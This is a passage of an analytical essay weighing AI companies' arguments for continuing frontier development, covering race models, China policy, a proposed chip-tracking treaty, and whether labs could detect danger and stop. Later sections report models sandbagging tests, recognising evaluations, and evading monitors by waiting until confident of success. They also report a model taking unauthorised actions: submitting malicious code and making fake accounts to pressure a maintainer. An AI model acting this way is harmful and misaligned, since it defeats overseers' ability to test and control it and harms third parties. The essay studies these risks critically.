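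People don't have to go nearly that far to change the answer. The LessWrong reader who corrected Bostrom's table also reran the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety work that removes 10 percent of it a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Those who wait still expect to live about 1,008 years, instead of 1,120. When the reader raised the sacrifice to half of life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's basic table. These results show how long people could wait if they accepted these sacrifices, not how long a wait would be best for future generations.

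Counting future people doesn't justify waiting forever, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might end humanity first, and a safe superintelligence might prevent that. Suppose such dangers carry a 0.1 percent extinction risk each year and a successful launch would remove them. If AI's own risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's timing formula, with the risk of extinction in place of the ordinary death rate, gives a wait of about 22 years, by which time the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. On these assumptions, people who care about the distant future should want superintelligence eventually but refuse to launch it at anything close to the risks its builders now cite.

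## Test the defence that rivals would build it anyway

Waiting for safer AI can prevent more deaths than it causes, but only if the whole industry waits, and no single company can arrange that. If one company stopped, less careful rivals might carry on, which would make stopping pointless or even harmful. If this argument, the *race defence*, holds, a company can believe an alarming estimate of extinction risk and still be right to continue.

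### How Anthropic makes the case

Amodei made this argument in January 2026. He wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor. If one company held back, its rivals would get there "nearly as fast". If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he could see no way to make them stop. He proposed slowing the authoritarian countries instead, by refusing to sell them advanced chips and the machines that make chips. Democracies could then use the extra lead, a few years at most, to build AI more carefully.

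This explains why somebody will build powerful AI, but a company also needs a reason to be one of the builders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic can leave the world with less risk from AI than if the company did not exist. He says the chance of disaster depends on how people build AI. Anthropic can publish safety methods for other companies to adopt, and its reputation for responsibility attracts staff whom its rivals also want. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

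Many people in the industry agree that slowing down alone is hard. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement now signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country. Stuart Russell claims that chief executives want to "disarm" but would be fired for doing so alone. According to Courthouse News, he bases this on what some have said publicly and others have told him privately.

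Russell's account is better evidence of what the executives want than of whether they are right to continue. Even if a chief executive would lose his job for stopping, his decision to stop could still benefit other people. The excuse is also weaker at Anthropic, because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, rejects the premise that competition forces labs to be careless. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that every lab has the incentive to train its models safely and "the ability to take its own actions" to do so. So Meta, at least, cannot use competition as an excuse for carelessness, and if he is right, no other lab can either.

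### Three claims inside one argument

"If we stop, others will build it" can mean that stopping changes nothing, that the outcome is safer if a careful developer leads, or that a hostile state must not win. People often switch between these claims, although each needs different evidence.

The claim that stopping changes nothing is usually an exaggeration, because if rivals would build it only "nearly as fast", stopping still causes some delay. For people alive today, a six-month delay would be worthwhile if it cut a 10 percent extinction risk by about 0.35 percentage points, half the reduction needed to justify a one-year delay.

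If a company would change nothing by leaving, it would also struggle to show that staying makes much difference. Amodei argues that a company may be unable to decide whether the world gets powerful AI but can still affect how safely people build it. That position is consistent, but the influence he describes works through competition, which also makes rivals hurry. He acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

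The fear of a hostile state could justify continuing to build frontier AI even if American companies were no more careful than Chinese ones. But it only justifies keeping a national lead, so it gives Anthropic and OpenAI no reason to race each other faster than that lead requires.

### What difference one company makes

An actor's *counterfactual risk* is the risk if it keeps building minus the risk if it stops. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

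| Who continues | Extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% |
| Only a careless rival | 20% |
| The rival and a careful company whose influence helps | 18% |
| The rival and a careful company that speeds up the race | 23% |

If the careful company's influence helps, joining the race lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 160 million lives in expectation. If joining mainly speeds up the race, the risk rises from 20% to 23%, and 240 million more people die in expectation.

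The company can't be sure in advance which of these it will do. Let p be the probability that its influence helps. Joining lowers the overall risk only if

18p + 23(1 − p) < 20, which means p > 60 percent.

A company with good intentions and a 50 percent chance of helping should therefore stay out. The confidence it needs depends on how much harm it would do if wrong compared with how much good it would do if right. If the possible harm were 1 point instead of 3, the company would need to be only 33 percent confident.

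Critics who blame the careful company for the whole 18 percent misuse such figures, because the risk would be 20 percent without it. Its defenders are also wrong to be comfortable with 18 percent just because the company lowers the risk by 2 points. The risk would be 2 percent if everyone stopped, and the extra 16 points amount to 1.28 billion expected deaths. At best, the race defence justifies one company's decision to take part in development that everyone should stop.

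The comparison also depends on when the company makes it. The alternative to founding Anthropic was a world with one fewer competitor and less investment in the same goal. If Anthropic closed today, its discoveries would remain in use and many of its staff would probably join rivals. The race defence could therefore justify keeping Anthropic open without justifying its founding, or the reverse.

### How sound reasoning produces a bad result

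Suppose two companies each consider themselves careful and the other careless. Each calculates that the risk will be 20 percent if it leaves and 18 percent if it stays. Both stay, and the world faces an 18 percent risk instead of the 2 percent it would face if both left. Each company's arithmetic is correct, but at least one may be wrong to think itself careful.

If the companies care only about reducing the risk, they are in what game theorists call an *assurance game*, in which each side continues only because it lacks assurance that the other would stop. A company whose rival had stopped would raise the risk above 2 percent by continuing, so it would stop too. People often call this situation a *prisoner's dilemma*, but that is a harder problem to solve, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does.

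The race between AI companies becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each would rather win alone than have everyone stop, perhaps for the profit or the power. Such a company may still be right that stopping alone would achieve little. But its rivals aren't its reason for continuing, since it would continue even if they stopped. The defence that rivals would build it anyway is fully honest only from a company that would stop if the others did.

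Stopping might also persuade a rival to follow. Let q be the chance that it does, and suppose the rival would certainly continue otherwise. Stopping is then better if

2q + 20(1 − q) < 18, which means q > 11 percent.

The 11 percent threshold is low because stopping together would remove 16 percentage points of risk, whereas stopping alone would add only 2. The real chance that every rival would follow could still be lower, because one holdout among several is enough to keep the race going. If three rivals each had an independent 40 percent chance of following, the chance that all three would is about 6 percent.

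### What race models show

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

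A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At zero enmity, a team is equally happy whoever succeeds. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, a small cut in safety, d, raises a team's chance of winning by d/μ. That is worth e × s × d/μ to the team. The cut also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, which costs it d/n, because each of the n teams wins one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

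s = μ/(n × e), or 1 if that is smaller.

No team can then improve its prospects by changing its safety level alone. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In the model, each extra team makes a disaster more likely, which should worry anyone who enters the race to make it safer. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they distrusted Google with the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their company in 2021, and Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later started his own. Each could see the others as the reason to enter. But the model is unfair to them in one respect. It assumes that all teams are equally willing to cut safety and that none can improve the others by example, so it leaves out the Race to the Top.

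Another version of the model supports Amodei's belief that a lead lets a developer take more care. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead cuts that to 40 percent. So export controls that increase a country's lead but also make its rival more hostile could leave both countries no safer.

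The three authors also found, to their surprise, that more information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when each knows how capable the other is, because teams with similar capabilities then know the race is close.

Later work puts more weight on how soon somebody could win. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulated competitors who copy whichever strategy is succeeding. When one of them can become dominant quickly, those who ignore safety tend to win. In a long race they win less reliably, and strict rules can sometimes do more harm than good by holding back useful innovation. Models like these show that a race can produce carelessness even if nobody in it is unusually reckless, though they cannot provide a real probability of disaster.

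### "Someone else will do it" as a moral argument

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. Later the bandits develop scruples, so each takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit can say that he harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

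Glover would count each bandit's share of the harm even when it is too small for anyone to notice. The same reply works against a company that says it is only a small part of a large industry. If the company raises the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds 8 million expected deaths.

But the bandits' excuse differs from the race defence because each bandit adds to the total harm, whereas a company that says a rival would take its place claims to add none. Glover took that claim seriously, because someone who judges actions by their results has little reason to object if the results would be the same. He also considered side effects, such as the example a refusal sets. If a leading company stopped because of the danger, governments and other companies would have a strong reason to believe its warning.

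Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, had described a harder case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with young children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research more eagerly. If only the results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as just one more factor to weigh, when a person is specially responsible for what he himself does.

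Safety-minded people in AI sometimes sound like George, and his case gives them some support. If joining really did save 160 million expected lives, refusing in order to avoid personal wrongdoing would mean giving up those lives for the sake of one's own integrity. The people at risk might well prefer a builder with a bad conscience to a higher chance of dying.

The defence is weaker for a company than for George. There is only one job at the laboratory, so by taking it George keeps the enthusiast out. Anthropic entered the field without replacing OpenAI, and both now build frontier AI. George's reluctance would also slow the research. His excuse would sound much worse if he became the laboratory's most productive chemist and other laboratories hired more people to keep up with him. An employee who takes a post that somebody else would otherwise fill is closer to George's position than the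 company is.

### The dispute over China

Amodei fears that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI could use autonomous weapons and mass surveillance to establish a global dictatorship. He thinks others might never catch up with the leader, because each generation of AI can help design the next. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but thinks democratic governments and AI companies might also abuse such power.

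This is a serious reason to care who builds powerful AI first, but it has to outweigh the extra risk from hurrying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing brings a 20 percent risk of extinction and a 10 percent risk of global dictatorship, while slowing down brings 12 percent and 25 percent. Racing then adds 8 percentage points of extinction risk and removes 15 points of dictatorship risk. Racing is better only if dictatorship is more than 8/15, or 53 percent, as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks people would eventually overthrow the dictators will probably rate dictatorship below that.

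In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race could end in a Chinese victory, a war between the superpowers or the loss of human control over AI. War becomes more likely if either side fears that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders who treat the race as inevitable could help to start it.

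In *The Race to What?*, the debate coach and writer Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. That is a good question for people who call for speed, because no country wins the race if nobody controls the AI.

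In January 2026 Amodei called even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September he had written, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that "we must slow the pace". He said he had changed his view because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. But he also set a limit, quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026): if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them.

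That lead may be too short for his plan. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Slowing down instead of pausing would produce the same total delay. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese ones carried on as before, the Chinese would catch up after a year, but the Americans would have done six months' work in that time, so the delay would still be six months. To gain a year or two, the United States would need a longer lead or slower Chinese progress.

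The United States might slow China's progress by slowing its own. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that Chinese companies *distil* American models, meaning they train their own systems on those models' outputs, and could also steal American models and methods. With weaker American models to learn from, they would progress more slowly. Suppose that halving the American pace reduced the Chinese pace by a quarter. China would then need two years to catch up, and the delay would double from six months to a year. Nobody has measured this effect well, but it undermines the assumption that Chinese progress would continue unchanged.

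China called the September proposal to slow down together a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Its suspicion is understandable, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it chips. But agreement may still be possible. In November Amodei praised White House steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China.

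### Whether the companies act as if they believe it

A company that continues only because of its rivals should want a way to stop every company. It should campaign for binding limits, announce the conditions under which it would stop, and avoid speeding up the race. Passing these tests wouldn't prove a company's motives, but it would be hard to do through statements alone.

The leading companies have moved a long way towards supporting binding limits. In January Amodei thought transparency laws were the right place to start. By November he wanted legislation that set speed limits to prevent complete recursive self-improvement. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and, in a passage Huamani quotes, an international approach to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

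Neither company is asking for a halt now, and Altman says AI progress will remain rapid. *Pacing*, the companies' preferred word, means less than it seems to. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking and pacing to not strapping a rocket to the car. The voluntary White House accord of September 29, which includes internal controls and audits, is weaker still. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

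Conditional offers to stop are rarer and vaguer. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead, but OpenAI would decide which projects qualified. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning the race, and OpenAI was still competing with it.

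A company making a more useful offer would say which companies and countries had to join, what each would stop doing, and who would check. Rivals could then accept the offer or be seen to refuse. A company that is really waiting for the others would lose little by making such an offer, so the lack of detail counts against the defence. Companies do have one good excuse, which is that an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could break competition law. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

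Amodei calls a pause "undesirable" as well as infeasible. He cites the danger from authoritarian states, AI's benefits, and his belief that people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it lost that belief. The last two reasons would still apply if every rival agreed to stop. They may be good reasons, but he has to defend them against the calculations about benefits and delay, where the existence of rivals doesn't support his case.

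The companies' record is weakest on pace. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion while Amodei, its chief executive, was calling for a slowdown. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both can be true, but Anthropic uses its own models to speed up the development of their successors, and Amodei says this practice, across the industry, is the main reason AI is now advancing so much faster.

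David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted regulation that suited them. The dare is partly unfair, because under the race defence, stopping alone would be useless. But by Amodei's own reasoning, American companies could slow down by as much as their lead without letting China pass them. Up to that limit, their main rivals are one another. Within nine hours on September 12, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company and the chairman of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace, which made it much harder for any of the four to say that the others would never agree.

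Altman went further, saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That standard would rule out citing rivals to defend any step he considers reckless.

### A treaty to stop everyone

Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for a joint halt, a treaty led by the United States and China. It would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people could build it safely, and would leave today's AI systems in use.

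The treaty would ban using more than 10^24 calculations to train a model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many calculations to train.

Inspectors would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and would follow new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt their projects.

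Amodei complains that nobody could enforce a halt, but he also calls chips the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and relies on that bottleneck to hold China back. The same bottleneck would make it possible to verify that both countries had stopped. The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar point in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, available on openparliament.ca. He said company heads want somebody to defuse the race but wrongly believe it can't happen, and that the race could not continue at anything like its current pace without huge supplies of chips. A treaty is still much harder than an export ban, because both China and the United States would have to admit inspectors.

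Scher and colleagues acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments could abuse the powers the treaty gave them. The treaty would also have to ban some kinds of AI research, because better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. That ban would be the hardest part to police, since a few people with a new idea are much easier to hide than a data centre.

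The paper concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but that could change. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) criticized people who would spend 15 years trying to make superintelligence safe but dismissed coordinating to stop it as unrealistic. People who want slower development may not accept inspections and a research ban, but leaders who call agreement impossible have to take into account how little anyone has tried to reach one.

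Delay also makes a treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that as chips spread and algorithms improve, dangerous training will need less equipment and be harder for inspectors to detect. A company that makes frontier AI cheaper to build therefore makes it more likely that someone else will eventually build it anyway.

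## Test the defence that companies can stop in time

Competition may give a company a reason to build its next model, but not every model after that. Executives can argue that the extinction estimates refer to a future superintelligence, that today's models are low-risk, and that they will review each model before building a stronger one. If they are right, a company can believe in a 10 percent risk of extinction and still keep building for now, because it can stop before it builds a dangerous model.

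Evan Hubinger agrees that superintelligence is the danger and that current models are low-risk. But in a September post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. The defence therefore depends on Anthropic stopping if it still has no plan when it needs one.

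Amodei gives the best version of the argument. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a fair reply to the Russian roulette comparison, because a player who could check the chamber before each pull would be in little danger, as long as he checked properly and put the gun down when he saw a bullet.

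### How much risk stopping could remove

Let R be the risk if nobody ever stops, d the chance that the company detects the danger in time, and s the chance that it stops once it has. Then

remaining risk = R × (1 − d × s).

Suppose the risk R is 25 percent if the company never stops, and the company has a 60 percent chance of detecting the danger and a 50 percent chance of stopping if it does. The remaining risk is 0.25 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5), or 17.5 percent, so these precautions remove less than a third of the original risk.

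| Chance of detection | Chance of stopping | Risk left from 25% | Risk left from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 17.5% | 7% |
| 100% | 50% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 60% | 100% | 10% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| 96% | 96% | 2% | 0.8% |

A company needs to be good at both detecting danger and stopping, because one that detects perfectly but stops only half the time still leaves half the risk. Cutting the risk from 25 percent to the 2 percent that Scott Aaronson would accept requires d × s to be 0.92, or about 96 percent for each if the two are equal. Starting from 10 percent, it requires 0.8, or about 89 percent for each.

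A defender can reply that a company reviews many models, so it gets several chances to notice a problem. If three reviews each had an independent 60 percent chance of catching it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. But the reviews may all fail for the same reason. If a model can recognise the first test and behave well during it, it can probably do the same in the next two, and three reviews would then be little more likely to catch the problem than one.

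The formula favours the company's defence because it counts the danger as over once one company stops. If there is a 50 percent chance that a rival would then cause the same disaster, the risk in the first row rises from 17.5 percent to about 21 percent.

Applying the formula to a leader's published estimate may also count the same precaution twice, because the estimate may already allow for companies stopping. Suppose Amodei's 25 percent, which covers more than extinction, already assumed a 60 percent chance of detection and a 50 percent chance of stopping. The risk without any stopping would then be 25/0.7, or about 36 percent, and he couldn't cite his willingness to stop to reduce the 25 percent further.

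### Why today's models are low-risk

The claim about current models has outside support. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The report covers the models Anthropic had by July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model it had not released. Three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on this risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic's rating was right.

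But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A model that is safe because it is too weak to do much harm will lose that protection when its developer makes it stronger, as every frontier company is trying to do. So although the low rating is a good reason not to panic about the models of July 2026, it gives us almost no reason to expect that companies could control a superintelligence.

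The review was also light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from its own models has already risen once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" in February 2026, then raised it to "low" in August while noting that the evidence might still support the earlier rating. The change was in the wrong direction, but one step on an informal scale is too little to extrapolate from.

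Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine its oversight without anyone noticing. The absence of serious sabotage in its records is good evidence that none occurred if this claim is true, but very weak evidence if it is false. Anthropic lists the possibility that the claim is wrong among the limitations of its analysis, along with the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow. Sudden change would be especially bad for a company that relies on reviewing one model before building the next, because a reassuring review of the old model would be weak evidence about the new one.

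### Whether a company would detect the danger

Häggström argues that the tests companies run before releasing a model "fundamentally" do not work. His example is OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which covered four dangerous abilities: hacking, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, persuading people, and acting autonomously. OpenAI scored a model from low to critical on each, and the highest score became the model's overall rating.

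His most obvious complaint is that no finite set of tests can cover every situation in which a model will be used. People were still discovering new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. He also points out that a clever enough model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Testers could then trust the result only if they already knew the model was honest, which is one of the things they need to establish. Finally, the staff who test a model are exposed to it before anyone knows whether it is safe, so a dangerously persuasive model would influence them first.

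Häggström goes too far when he calls such tests "strictly speaking, useless". If a model helps a tester design a weapon, the company has learned something important, even though the model may be hiding other abilities. But companies go wrong when they treat a good result as proof of safety. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

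Tests can also affect people who have nothing to do with them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to AISI, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but no harm resulted. Neither Anthropic nor AISI had forecast the behaviour before the incident.

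Models are also getting better at noticing tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Testers who see good behaviour therefore can't easily tell whether it would continue when the model believed nobody was checking, although the finding doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better.

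#### Monitoring models in use

Besides testing models, companies monitor them as they work, often by having another AI system read a model's actions and written reasoning, so that they can block a harmful step before it happens. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

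Anthropic's risk report contains a good argument for monitoring. A misaligned model would probably have to try something harmful several times, and many of those attempts would be monitored. If monitors had an independent 30 percent chance of catching each attempt, they would have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of catching at least one of ten. So even a weak monitor could give a company a high chance of discovering slow sabotage, such as a model repeatedly planting faults in code.

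The same monitor has a 30 percent chance of catching a single attempt. It would do worse against a model that waited until it was confident of success. The argument is therefore weakest for an irreversible takeover, the event that matters most here. Anthropic thinks it would probably prevent irreversible harm from its July models too, but its caveats about covert abilities also apply to that judgement.

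The tools are also losing some of their value. AISI warned in May 2026 that oversight was likely to become harder, and then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found many of them weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This is evidence against expecting detection to improve as the stakes rise. A defender could fairly say that researchers have only just begun to measure the problem and may reverse the trend, but the companies are continuing to build frontier AI in the meantime.

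#### How long it took to find one incident

Anthropic's search of its own records is the best evidence of how detection works in practice. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 *transcripts*, the records of what a model did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, and that in August Anthropic found a fourth case among them, from January.

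Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four cases and nothing else as serious. The company deserves credit for searching thoroughly and publishing an embarrassing result. But in the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into somebody's systems, and Anthropic didn't know this when it published a risk report covering the model in February. The seven-month delay did little damage here, but it would be far too long if the incident were the start of a loss of control.

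#### Warning thresholds and redacted evidence

A company can also have the evidence but disagree with outside reviewers about what it means. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed that threshold, in which case it should have triggered a warning and did not.

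Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. For a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, is respectable, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But the public has to take them largely on trust, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

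Nobody can calculate d from all this, but a figure above 90 percent seems reasonable for a clumsy or repeated failure by a model with today's abilities. For a much more capable system that recognises tests and needs to succeed only once, a company can only hope that it would notice, and even 60 percent looks optimistic.

### Whether it would then stop

Companies have stopped before, which is a point in their favour. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

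These pauses show that s is above zero even in a race, but not that it is anywhere near 96 percent. The September pause lasted 11 days and dealt with a leak that engineers could find and close. Stopping before superintelligence might mean giving up the company's main product line for years, on evidence that its own experts interpret differently. Ten days after announcing the August pause, OpenAI began training its next, more powerful model. The 35-second switch is useful once a company has decided to stop, but that decision takes longer.

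Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar distinction about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks the company can probably manage AI safety if it mainly requires "operational excellence" and people who care, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. The pauses so far have been tests of operational excellence.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after its own incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations. AISI resumed most of the tests about two months after reporting the incident. The same decision would cost a company much more, because AISI has no shareholders and loses no customers when it stops.

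#### Safety cases

OpenAI's November rules may matter more than its pauses. They require a *safety case* and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Requiring a safety case could change what happens when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. A company relying on an alarm continues unless it finds a problem, even if it has missed a danger, whereas one relying on a safety case stops unless it can show that the model is safe. Applied strictly, this requirement would answer much of the criticism of testing, because the company would have to explain why the model couldn't be deceiving it, instead of having to catch the deception. This is close to the burden of proof that Häggström wants developers to bear.

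It would also probably stop the work. If no company has a plan for aligning superintelligence, none can write an honest safety case for it. The rules are therefore only as good as the standard of proof, and OpenAI judges whether its own case meets it. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all while it races for customers and investors. Even a sincere review board inside a company can find it hard to reject an argument that hundreds of colleagues need it to accept.

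#### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in that policy, The Next Web reports. It now offers to slow down only if its rivals verifiably do the same, because it thinks stopping alone would achieve much less.

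That may be a sensible policy for a company in a race, but it damages the defence that the company can stop in time. If Anthropic detected a danger while its rivals carried on, it could use that reasoning to justify continuing. An executive can't reassure the public that the company will stop when it sees danger and also say that stopping alone is nearly pointless. At the least, she has to say which dangers are bad enough that the company would stop even if its rivals didn't.

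Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic no longer believed that people can build AI safely, and that promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. But the condition for stopping is hard to meet, because someone can believe that a safe method exists while having no idea what it is, which is roughly the situation Hubinger describes. A more protective promise would be to stop unless the company knew how to build the next system safely.

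His proposal for embedded evaluators is more concrete. It would give outside experts ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier company, much as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. They would check that the company kept its commitments and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and the company has begun working with such evaluators. They should make problems easier to detect, and a company would find it harder to ignore a warning that outsiders had also seen. But the role he describes, which is to verify, report and assess, doesn't include the power to halt a training run.

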